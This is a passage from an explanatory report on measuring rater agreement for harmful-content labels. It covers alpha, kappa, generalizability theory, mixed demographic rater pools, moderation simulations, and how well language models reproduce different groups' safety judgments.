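| Comments | Chance that a rater in group A says "harmful" | Chance that a rater in group B says "harmful" |
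|---|---|---|
| 40 clearly harmful | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 40 clearly harmless | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 contested | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If each rater has a chance p of calling a comment harmful, two raters disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Within group A, that is 0.095 for the clear comments and 0.18 for the contested ones, so observed disagreement is

0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.112

In group A, 58% of labels are "harmful", so expected disagreement is 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.487. Observed disagreement is 0.112, so alpha is 1 − 0.112/0.487, or 0.77. Group B also has an alpha of 0.77. By the usual cut-offs, either group's labels would support tentative conclusions, although the majorities in the two groups give opposite labels to a fifth of the comments.

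Now suppose that each group supplies half of the pool. A rater drawn at random calls a contested comment harmful half of the time, so two raters disagree about it with probability 0.5. Observed disagreement rises to 0.176, expected disagreement is 0.5, and alpha falls to 0.65. This is below the 0.667 cut-off, so the data count as poor even though the raters are as careful as before.

Cross-group agreement is lower still. Raters from different groups disagree about a contested comment with probability 0.82, which gives a score of 0.53. In a pool split evenly between the two groups, half of all rater pairs are cross-group, so the pooled alpha of 0.65 is midway between 0.53 and the within-group score of 0.77.

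If group A makes up 80% of the pool, only 32% of rater pairs include someone from each group, and alpha is 0.69. A randomly chosen rater calls a contested comment harmful with probability 0.74. With enough raters per comment, including group B therefore lowers alpha without changing any majority label from what group A would have chosen alone.

Alpha drops to the cut-off when group B reaches about 30% of the pool, but the majority labels don't change until group B passes 50%. Between those points, a project would get the same majority labels as from group A alone, but might discard them because of the low alpha.

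A project with a half-and-half pool could also raise alpha from 0.65 to 0.77 by dismissing everyone in group A or everyone in group B. The two choices would produce opposite labels for all 20 contested comments.

### Rare labels can make alpha rise

Alpha and kappa can both be low despite high agreement when raters use one label much more often than the other. *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering* (2020) gives an example in which two people agree on 80% of their decisions but kappa is only 0.375. That kappa implies chance agreement of 0.68, which is what two people get if each uses the same label 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they had used both labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

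Two raters can agree on most items and still have a low kappa, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. In an extreme case from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two sets of scores for the form of legal summaries matched 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. The percentage corresponds to 22 matches out of 28. If all 22 matches were on the same score, and one rater gave a different score four times and the other twice, chance agreement would be 80.6%, slightly higher than the raters' actual agreement.

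The same effect can make alpha rise when a pool becomes more mixed. Suppose that for 80 of 100 comments, every rater has a 0.02 probability of calling each comment harmful. For the other 20, the probability is 0.1 for raters in group A and 0.9 for raters in group B.

| Pool | Share of "harmful" labels | Percent agreement | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
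| Group A | 3.6% | 93% | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.03 |
| Group B | 19.6% | 93% | 0.067 | 0.315 | 0.79 |
| Half and half | 11.6% | 87% | 0.131 | 0.205 | 0.36 |

Raters in group A agree on 93% of labels, but they so rarely say "harmful" that they would agree almost as often by chance. Going from group A alone to a half-and-half pool nearly doubles observed disagreement, from 0.067 to 0.131. Expected disagreement triples, so alpha rises from 0.03 to 0.36. Cross-group agreement is just 0.10, but someone who saw only the two alphas might conclude that the new raters had brought the pool closer together.

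Alpha is higher in the mixed pool partly because it depends on how well the ratings distinguish one item from another, and group A's ratings hardly do this. A single "harmful" label from group A is weak evidence that a comment is one of the 20. In the mixed pool, raters call those comments harmful half of the time and the others only 2% of the time, so the labels separate them better. But part of that separation reflects disagreement between the two groups.

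Researchers have long disputed whether the paradox is a fault in kappa. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), the statistician Kilem Gwet objects that kappa uses all the ratings to calculate chance agreement, as if raters had assigned them all at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. By population they mean the items being rated, not the raters. If almost every comment is harmless, raters have few real differences to detect.

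With two labels, Gwet's alternative, AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of labels that are "harmful", so the estimate can never exceed 0.5. In the rare-label example, AC1 falls from 0.93 for group A to 0.83 for the half-and-half pool. Percent agreement also falls, while alpha rises.

But AC1 has a serious weakness here. If the raters in group A ignored the comments and each called a random 3.6% of them harmful, they would still agree on 93% of labels and AC1 would still be 0.93, but alpha would be zero. Alpha's low score is the more useful warning when the goal is to find a few harmful comments among many harmless ones.

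The choice of statistic can also change how strong agreement appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. For one pair, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757. The study describes these as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement, using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, so the "substantial" label doesn't mean much here.

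### Lower reliability with a more accurate average

A mixed pool can also produce more valid scores despite having lower reliability. In the main example of the earlier rating model, the variances are 0.4 for the intended value, 0.3 for the group's reading and 0.3 for noise. One group alone has a reliability of 0.70, and the average of ten of its raters correlates at 0.74 with the intended value.

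Now suppose the pool consists of two equal groups whose readings are independent of each other. Reliability is 0.70 within each group and 0.40 between them, as before. Half of all pairs cross the groups, so the pooled reliability is

0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55

If five raters from each group score every item, the average contains half of each group's reading. Averaging two independent readings halves their variance, from 0.3 to 0.15. The correlation with the intended value is

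√(0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15 + 0.03)) = 0.83

Reliability has fallen from 0.70 to 0.55, while the correlation with the intended value has risen from 0.74 to 0.83, even though no rater has become a better judge. The two groups make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the project averages their ratings. These differences also make raters disagree more often, which lowers reliability.

How much the average improves depends on how closely the groups' readings resemble each other:

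| Correlation between the two groups' readings | Reliability, one rater | Correlation of ten-rater average with intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same reading) | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| −1 (exactly opposite) | 0.40 | 0.96 |

If both groups have the same bias, mixing them changes nothing. If one group overrates every item that the other underrates, and by the same amount, reliability is lowest and the average is most accurate.

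Mixing can also make the average worse. Suppose group A has no reading of its own, perhaps because its members understand the coded insults in the comments, while group B's reading still has a variance of 0.3. The average rating from ten group A raters would correlate at 0.96 with the intended value. Replacing five of them with raters from group B would lower that correlation to 0.89. Reliability would fall only from 0.57 to 0.56, so it would barely reflect the drop in correlation.

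### When one group is stricter

Two groups can rank comments in the same order but give them different scores. Whether this counts as disagreement depends on how the project will use the ratings. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of attractiveness. One rater's tendency to score every face higher matters little if researchers want the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces, but it matters a great deal if they want all faces above a fixed score. The same applies to a website with a fixed toxicity cutoff.

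Researchers therefore distinguish absolute agreement, which counts differences in severity against the raters, from consistency, which ignores them. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give formulas that amount to

absolute agreement = item variance / (item variance + severity variance + noise variance)

consistency = item variance / (item variance + noise variance)

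Suppose two groups of equal size read every item the same way, but group B rates each one a point lower. The item variance is 0.7 and the noise variance is 0.3. Each group is half a point from the pool's average, so the severity variance is 0.5², or 0.25. Absolute agreement is 0.7/1.25, or 0.56, and consistency is 0.70. Alpha is also 0.56.

That is almost the same as the 0.55 for two equally strict groups with independent readings. The two pools need different remedies, since a constant correction would fix only the severity difference. Their consistency scores differ clearly, at 0.70 for the first pool and 0.55 for the second.

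Large severity differences occur in practice. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate how well emojis chosen by AI models captured the emotion of a sentence. On a five-point scale, the raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. The correlations between pairs of raters, which these gaps don't affect, were 0.17 or 0.18, while alpha for all three was 0.014. Severity explains only part of the low alpha, since the correlations are low too.

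A smaller gap between groups of raters can have a similar effect if the items differ little. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and peer feedback, one group of raters scored a criterion about 0.3 points lower than another. Most disagreements were between neighboring scores, but alpha was close to zero.

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both scores and reporting both if they differ. They warn that the simplest form of the intraclass correlation, which has no term for rater severity, is misleading when some raters are stricter than others. Severity can be separated from noise only if raters judge overlapping sets of items.

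This separation is harder for yes-or-no labels. In the first example, group A says "harmful" more often than group B, so the contested comments could simply be borderline ones that a stricter group counts as harmful. Suppose instead that group A labels only ten of the contested comments harmful and group B labels only the other ten harmful. The groups are now equally strict, but the scores barely change. Alpha is 0.78 within each group and 0.65 for the whole pool, and cross-group agreement is 0.52. A researcher would have to compare how often each group says "harmful" to notice the difference. Those rates are 58% and 42% in the first example and 50% for both groups in this one.

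### More raters or more kinds of rater

Averaging makes scores more reliable. If r is the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on a dataset in which 13 people rate how similar two words are in meaning. They collected two complete new sets of ratings and compared them. Reliability was 0.574 for single raters and 0.940 for averages of 13, for which the formula predicts 0.946.

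The formula describes how well new raters from the same pool would reproduce the average. Its result always approaches 1 as the number of raters grows, even if they all share a false assumption. It gives 0.96 for ten raters from one group with r = 0.70, and 0.92 for ten drawn at random from the two-group pool with r = 0.55. The one-group average therefore scores higher, although it follows the intended value less closely.

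Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, asks a broader question: how well would the scores hold up if the project changed some condition, such as the raters or the groups they come from? It begins by splitting the variance in ratings into separate sources. For a pool with several groups, these could be

- differences between items that all groups recognize
- differences in severity between groups
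- group-by-item differences
- differences in severity between raters in the same group
- personal readings of particular items, slips and other noise

Researchers then estimate how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of groups and raters. This step is called a decision study. If the groups are equally strict and contribute equal numbers of raters, as in the rating model, the formula is

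reliability across groups = item variance / (item variance + group-by-item variance / number of groups + noise variance / number of raters)

Adding raters shrinks only the noise. The group-by-item variance shrinks only when the project adds groups. With the variances from the rating model, the figures are:

| Groups | Total raters per item | Reliability with new raters from the same groups | Reliability with new groups |
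|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1,000 | above 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Increasing the number of raters from ten to a thousand within the same group raises reliability across groups by only 0.02, while drawing ten raters from five groups raises it by 0.27. The table's figures rest on the assumption that the groups' readings are independent, and even this broader kind of reliability would not reveal a reading common to every group.

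Sadab and Sakhawat ran a decision study on their emoji ratings, which covered eight AI models and 290 sentences. Differences in severity between the three raters accounted for 29.1% of the analyzed variance, compared with 7.3% for differences between sentences. The raters also disagreed about which models were best, and adding sentences doesn't average out that disagreement. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that three raters could not produce a reliable ranking of the models with any number of sentences, and that a reliable ranking with the existing sentences would require 27 raters.

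The figure of 27 is probably too optimistic. In the same data, raters' disagreements about the models are larger than the differences between the models' average scores. The usual method would therefore estimate the real variance between models as zero, leaving no ranking for additional raters to recover.

How the variance splits between items and raters also depends on what researchers count as an error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analyzed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same people reviewed the labels and the reasons for them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the variance between items was about six times the variance between raters. When they instead counted labels that raters themselves later rejected, almost all the structured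 variance was between raters.

With only four raters, these estimates are rough. But when someone labels a comment differently from everyone else, one round can't show whether it was a slip or a settled opinion, and a second round helps to distinguish the two.

### What to report instead of one pooled number

A project that collects labels from two groups can publish a short table. For the two yes-or-no examples with half-and-half pools, it would contain these figures:

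| | Clear and contested comments | Rare label |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" labels, group A / group B | 58% / 42% | 3.6% / 19.6% |
| Percent agreement, group A / group B | 89% / 89% | 93% / 93% |
| Alpha, group A / group B | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.03 / 0.79 |
| Cross-group agreement | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, whole pool | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Comments with opposite majorities | 20 | 20 |

The pooled alphas differ widely even though each example has 20 contested comments. The other rows explain the difference. The table could also include the group association index, the ratio of in-group to cross-group agreement, but it can't replace the two figures it is calculated from.

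A pooled reliability score can hide disagreement between groups that each agree fairly well internally. In the facial-expression ratings in *Cross-replication Reliability*, agreement on "contentment" was 0.45 among raters in Mexico City and 0.64 among raters in Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between the two cities. Pooling them would give roughly 0.26, if both cities used the label about equally often. That is close to the 0.23 among raters in Budapest, a single group whose members often disagreed.

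Low agreement between groups should also be compared with agreement within each group. For "awe", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was 0.12. Correcting for the noise within each city raised the between-city figure to 0.69, so the two cities had broadly similar ideas of which faces showed awe.

If a dataset contains averaged ratings, Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing the reliability of the averages, which describes the data people will use, as well as the reliability of single raters, which describes the labeling process. The number of raters per item should appear next to both, because a project can raise the reliability of the averages simply by adding raters. For ratings on a scale, the project should also report absolute agreement and consistency.

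Even a complete set of reliability figures doesn't show who the raters were. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five online workers. For coherence, the reliability of the average rating was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the workers, but the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.04. Across four qualities, an AI model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the workers'. A developer could therefore describe the same model as well validated or useless, depending on which group they compared it with.

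The gap may also come partly from the procedure, because the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, while the workers rated once and alone. Narayanan concludes that researchers should name the panel when they report an agreement figure. It would be sensible to describe the procedure as well. Krippendorff similarly asks researchers to record the criteria they used to select raters and the training they gave them, so that others can repeat the work. He adds that there should be enough raters to cover the diversity of the people who will depend on the data, and that two may be too few.

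Projects have to plan for these comparisons when they recruit. Saakyan and colleagues recommend recruiting by cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity. The extra cost can be modest when groups differ sharply. In the first example, three raters from each group would give opposite majorities on about 19 of the 20 contested comments and only about one of the 80 clear ones. If the groups' chances of saying "harmful" were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, six raters would correctly reveal the split on only about eight of the 20.

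## What a mixed pool does to the labels

Adding a second group of raters usually lowers alpha, but a developer can't tell from that drop whether the labels have changed. To find out, researchers have different raters judge the same comments.

### Simulated moderators

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, did this with the survey by Kumar and colleagues, using 16,221 people's answers about 102,463 comments. Respondents had rated each comment's toxicity, which Chen and Lee scored from 0 to 4, and had also said whether the comment should stay up, should be removed, or whether that depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted an answer as a vote to remove only if it clearly called for removal, as 15% of the answers did.

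Each run of their simulation has four steps:

1. Draw a team of 20 respondents with a chosen makeup, such as 90% men.
2. Take every comment that at least one team member had rated.
3. Pick one of those members at random for each comment, and let that person's recorded answer decide whether it stays.
4. Compare a group's average toxicity rating of all these comments with its average for the ones that remain.

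If women's average rating falls from 1.0 to 0.8 after removal, the team has removed 20% of the toxicity that women perceive. Chen and Lee ran this 2,000 times for each makeup of the pool, weighting the draw to keep other traits, such as age and education, close to those of the US population.

As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in the toxicity women perceived fell from 22.5% to 12%. More realistic pools produced smaller differences. A pool that matched the US population removed 17.5% of the toxicity women perceived and 14.9% of what men perceived. A pool that matched Reddit's moderators, three-quarters of whom are men, removed 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

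Chen and Lee tested four realistic pools, including one that matched the US population. In all four, Black respondents had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. The reduction for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB respondents reached the same reduction as everyone else only when they made up more than about 40% of the pool, although they are about 6% of the US population.

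### Weaknesses in the simulation

In the main simulation, the person who decides whether to remove a comment also supplies one of the ratings used to measure the outcome. A woman who votes to remove a comment has usually rated it as toxic. With about five ratings per comment, her rating makes up roughly a third of the women's average. Removals by women would therefore reduce women's perceived toxicity more than men's even if the two groups had the same standards and only individuals differed.

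This problem is worst for small groups. Chen and Lee's figures imply that about 59% of ratings by Black respondents and 87% of ratings by Hispanic respondents were the only rating a comment received from that group. When a Hispanic respondent rated a comment, the "Hispanic view" of it was therefore usually one person's opinion.

It probably explains why the reduction for Hispanic respondents fell from 26.6% with the representative pool to about 15% with the pools that resembled actual moderators. Chen and Lee also ran a version in which a model estimated how people would have judged comments they hadn't seen, so the decider was rarely one of the comment's raters. In that version, the same change of pool lowered the reduction for Hispanic respondents by only 3 to 4 percentage points.

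The general pattern held. In the version with estimated votes, women's reduction was 3.7 points smaller than men's when women made up 10% of the pool and 8.3 points larger when they made up 90%. But Chen and Lee adjusted the estimated votes to match each group's observed link between toxicity and removal, which brings back some of the original problem.

A second weakness affects the results for Black and LGB respondents. Both groups rated the same comments about 0.3 points more toxic than White and non-LGB respondents did. Suppose removals lower one group's average rating from 1.0 to 0.84, or 16%. If another group rates every comment 0.3 points higher, the same removals lower its average from 1.3 to 1.14, or 12%. The second group looks less protected, although both groups agree on which comments are worst.

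Part of the gap may therefore arise because one group rates more strictly, not because moderators overlook particular comments. The gap still matters to users, because the stricter group sees more toxicity in the comments that remain.

Chen and Lee's simulation is good evidence that a pool's makeup can change which group benefits from moderation, but its exact percentages deserve little weight. Their respondents weren't trained moderators and had no written policy to apply, and the survey deliberately included many divisive comments. Chen and Lee don't claim to estimate what happens on any real platform.

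### Five raters at a time

*Whose View of Safety?* tested different pools of raters on AI-generated images. Its DIVE dataset contains 1,000 prompt-image pairs that people had submitted to a public challenge as unsafe. The 637 raters came in similar numbers from 30 groups, such as Black women of Generation Z. About 32 people rated each pair.

Safety evaluations often collect only three to five ratings per item. To imitate this, the researchers drew five ratings of each pair from one group and five from everyone else, and checked whether each average crossed a threshold for "unsafe". They repeated this 100 times and listed the pairs that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws.

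Of the 450 pairs about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (5% or 6%) that the other raters passed. White raters passed 17 bias pairs that the other raters flagged. In each category (bias, violence and sexual content), women flagged between 9 and 14 pairs that men passed. They also flagged most of what men flagged, so the difference between women and men looks mainly like one of severity.

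Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per pair, so each of the 100 draws of five came from nearly the same people. The repetitions show that the result didn't depend on which of the six a draw left out, but they don't show that six other South Asian raters would have agreed.

*Whose View of Safety?* also compared the full pool with three existing safety checks: raters trained in a safety policy and two automatic filters. All three passed the same 51% of the pairs, and most of those concerned bias. The paper calls the harms they missed "false negatives", which treats the diverse pool's most common answer as correct. But the trained raters applied guidelines, while the diverse raters gave their own opinions, so some of the gap may come from the difference in task.

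### Are the new labels closer to the intended value?

The main argument for a mixed pool is that it reveals harms a uniform pool would miss. DIVE gives examples, and Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items are unsafe to only one cultural group. The extra flags from a mixed pool can make a label more accurate if the label should record whether a post contains a coded insult, or whether it would upset any large group of users.

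But combining the new ratings with the old ones can produce a label that represents nobody. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of an angry Reddit comment about men who make laws on women's bodies. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, which suggests mild offense, but two of the women saw none and one found it very offensive.

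Pooling can also hide disagreement between cultures. If the two groups' ratings of the earlier comment about the Roman Catholic Church were pooled, 38% of the ratings would be "offensive", even though everyone in one group found the comment offensive and nobody in the other did.

Adding a few raters also rarely changes a majority vote. Suppose each rater in a project's usual pool has a 20% chance of calling a certain comment harmful, and each member of a second group has a 90% chance. With five raters per comment, the results are:

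| Raters from the second group | Chance of a "harmful" majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 41% |
| 3 | 82% |

Replacing one rater in five will usually leave the label unchanged. When Chen and Lee's simulation used majority votes of five raters, Black respondents remained less protected than White respondents until Black respondents made up about 60% of the pool. For LGB respondents, the figure was about 70%.

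If the label should record what most people in a country think, and the second group makes up a fifth of the country, the majority label should stay the same when that group joins the pool. But the label is wrong if the second group has recognized a coded insult that the other raters don't know.

### Raters who reject the intended value

Raters sometimes disagree with the moral value a label is meant to reflect. In one cultural group, four of the five raters didn't consider the earlier comment about Uganda and "violent homosexuality" hateful. If a website's policy forbids attacks on gay people, those four were wrong under that policy. Recruiting more people who share their view would make the pool more varied but the labels less accurate by that standard.

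The same problem arises with raters who score high on a scale of racist beliefs and see little racism in anti-Black posts. A developer could exclude these raters individually, but excluding a whole demographic or cultural group would be unfair and inaccurate, because group averages are a poor guide to individuals. For example, the fifth rater in that group did call the Uganda comment hateful.

Screening people by their attitudes is more precise, but it can recreate a pool of people who think alike. For example, developers who wrongly believe an ordinary phrase is a slur might exclude the people who could correct them.

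When a written policy exists, a better test is whether raters can apply it to clear examples. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality may still recognize that a post attacks gay people and apply a rule they dislike. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but the experiment didn't test people who objected to the rules.

If the label should instead record public opinion, raters with racist or homophobic views should count in proportion to their numbers, because a survey that left them out would understate how common those views are. But if a developer then enforces the majority's opinion as a rule, a common prejudice can become the filter's standard without anyone deciding that it should.

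Chen and Lee recommend considering "jury learning", in which a developer specifies which groups a model should imitate and in what proportions. This makes the choice visible and lets the developer test alternatives, but someone still has to justify the proportions.

### Majority vote, flagging by any group and separate labels

A project can label an item by majority vote, call it harmful if the majority of any group does, or keep a separate label for each group. To compare these methods, suppose three people from each of two groups rate every comment. On a harmless comment, each rater has a 5% chance of saying "harmful" by mistake. On a contested comment, each rater's chance of saying "harmful" is 90% in one group and 10% in the other.

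| What it takes to label a comment harmful | Harmless comment | Contested comment |
|---|---|---|
| At least four of the six raters | under 0.1% | 20% |
| A majority of either group | 1.4% | 97% |
| Any single rater | 26% | over 99% |

Letting either group flag a comment catches nearly all the contested ones and causes few false alarms. But false alarms become more common as the number of groups grows. With 30 groups, as in DIVE, and three raters in each, at least one group would flag a harmless comment about 20% of the time.

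Flagging a post whenever any group objects to it also assumes that wrongly removing a post does less harm than wrongly leaving it up. In one of the studies by Sap and colleagues, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive than liberal raters did. If their objection were enough to remove a post, the rule could silence Black users even though it was designed to protect minorities.

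Letting any single rater decide doesn't reliably protect small groups either, because most raters usually come from larger ones. Chen and Lee tested a rule that removed a comment if any of five moderators voted to remove it. Under this rule, the gap between Black and White respondents was 7 to 12 percentage points across the realistic pools, compared with 4 to 6 under a majority vote. The rule removes many more comments, so both groups probably perceived less toxicity, but White respondents gained more.

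Keeping a separate label for each group avoids having to choose between their judgments. In the example, one group would almost always label the contested comment harmful and the other harmless, and a website could decide later which label to use for which purpose. But each label would come from fewer people, so ordinary inconsistency can look like a difference between groups.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters give inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. For yes-or-no labels, random slips would produce this rate if each answer had about a 15% chance of differing from the rater's settled view. Two groups of three raters with the same views would then get different majority labels on about 11% of comments.

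Apparent differences between groups can also come from the analysis. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) took the majority label from each demographic group in the DICES chatbot data and trained a model to find the rules behind those labels. Many rules that seemed unique to one group were different ways of reaching labels that both groups agreed on.

For most purposes, it makes sense to store the individual ratings and the group totals, then combine them when the purpose is clear, because a project can't recover individual ratings from a majority vote.

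### Can language models replace diverse raters?

Recruiting several people from every group is expensive, so some developers want to use language models instead. Saakyan and colleagues used 7,119 items from three datasets to test whether models could predict if a majority of each of four cultural groups would find an item unsafe. They trained two models on part of the data and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as people from each group would.

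On two of the three datasets, the models did better than a program that always answers "unsafe". On D3CODE, the only one with ratings from all four cultural groups, they didn't consistently do better. They did worst on secular countries that emphasize survival and traditional countries that emphasize self-expression.

All four models were small, so the strongest current ones might do better. The target was also noisy, because a group's majority could rest on as few as three people. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses a firmer standard, with at least 50 members of the targeted group rating each of its 120 comments.

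Saakyan and colleagues had more success using models to find items that people from different cultures should check. They trained models to distinguish the 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3CODE from 485 that every group considered safe. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72, which combines the share of flagged comments that are sensitive with the share of sensitive comments that are flagged. Flagging every comment would have scored 0.67.

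The gain is small but could save work. If 110 of 1,000 comments are sensitive, and the model flags 72% of those and 28% of the safe ones, it would flag 328 comments. People would then find 79 of the 110 by checking about a third of the comments.

### Whose views do the models match?

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with those of individual raters in four datasets and found little demographic bias. The models matched White raters more often on offensiveness and politeness, but non-White raters more often on toxicity. The estimated probabilities of agreeing with each group were all between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among the human raters was a much better predictor than demographics of whether a model would match a given rater.

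Brown and colleagues go too far in concluding that underrepresenting particular groups isn't a substantial concern, because opposite errors can cancel out in average agreement. A model that matched White raters on half of the contested comments and Black raters on the other half would agree with both groups equally often. Brown and colleagues also combined all non-White raters into one group, which had only 65 people in the offensiveness data.

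Occhipinti and colleagues used the same offensiveness and politeness data, along with ratings of how intimate tweets were. They compared each group's full spread of ratings with those of 23 openly available models. The models matched White and college-educated raters best. Often only one Black rater had rated a given text, which makes the comparison less stable, but for most models the order of the groups stayed the same when the researchers controlled for the number of ratings.

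Both studies found that models are closer to White raters on offensiveness, but they reached different conclusions about whether this is a general tendency. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) also found demographic mismatches, but in its analysis of Davani and colleagues' offensiveness ratings, the closest groups varied from model to model.

Telling a model which group to represent doesn't reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. When Occhipinti and colleagues told models trained to follow instructions to answer as a Black rater, the models matched Black raters' offensiveness ratings less closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average was 0.052 above the overall average, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the overall average, yet telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. The models' ratings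 seemed to reflect a stereotype that these groups take offense easily.

In DIVE, adding demographics to the prompt raised a small Gemma model's average correlation with human ratings from 0.02 to 0.23. But 0.02 is so low that the original prompt may have failed, so the gain doesn't necessarily reflect any knowledge of the demographic groups.

Accuracy scores can also hide the effect of such prompts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether texts were hate speech while playing people with extreme political views. Accuracy hardly changed, but the largest Llama model labeled 31.5% of texts as hate speech when playing people on the authoritarian right and 36.7% when playing those on the libertarian left.

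### Agreement among models

High agreement among models is no better evidence than high agreement among similar people. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, used three models as raters and reported a reliability of 0.87. They take this and the models' low sensitivity to demographics as confirmation that such evaluations can be "demographically robust". But models trained on similar text can overlook the same things, and low sensitivity to demographics could even mean that the models missed real differences between groups.

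*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter check that compares models with people. It takes three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the test shows that disagreement has risen by less than 10%. The 18 models tested on 20 datasets passed in 35% of combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt.

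In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, agreement rose after the model replaced a person. Omar and colleagues suggest that in those cases the model may be a better choice than another rater from the same pool. An image dataset with known answers gives this some support, since no model less accurate than people passed there. But moral labels rarely have known answers, and a model that copies the majority's assumptions would also raise agreement.

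Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of raters with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed the test of whether it could replace the raters, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. For projects that want to represent both groups, they recommend running the test separately within each. That requires at least three raters from every group on each item, so a project has to recruit a diverse pool before it can find out whether a model could replace those raters.
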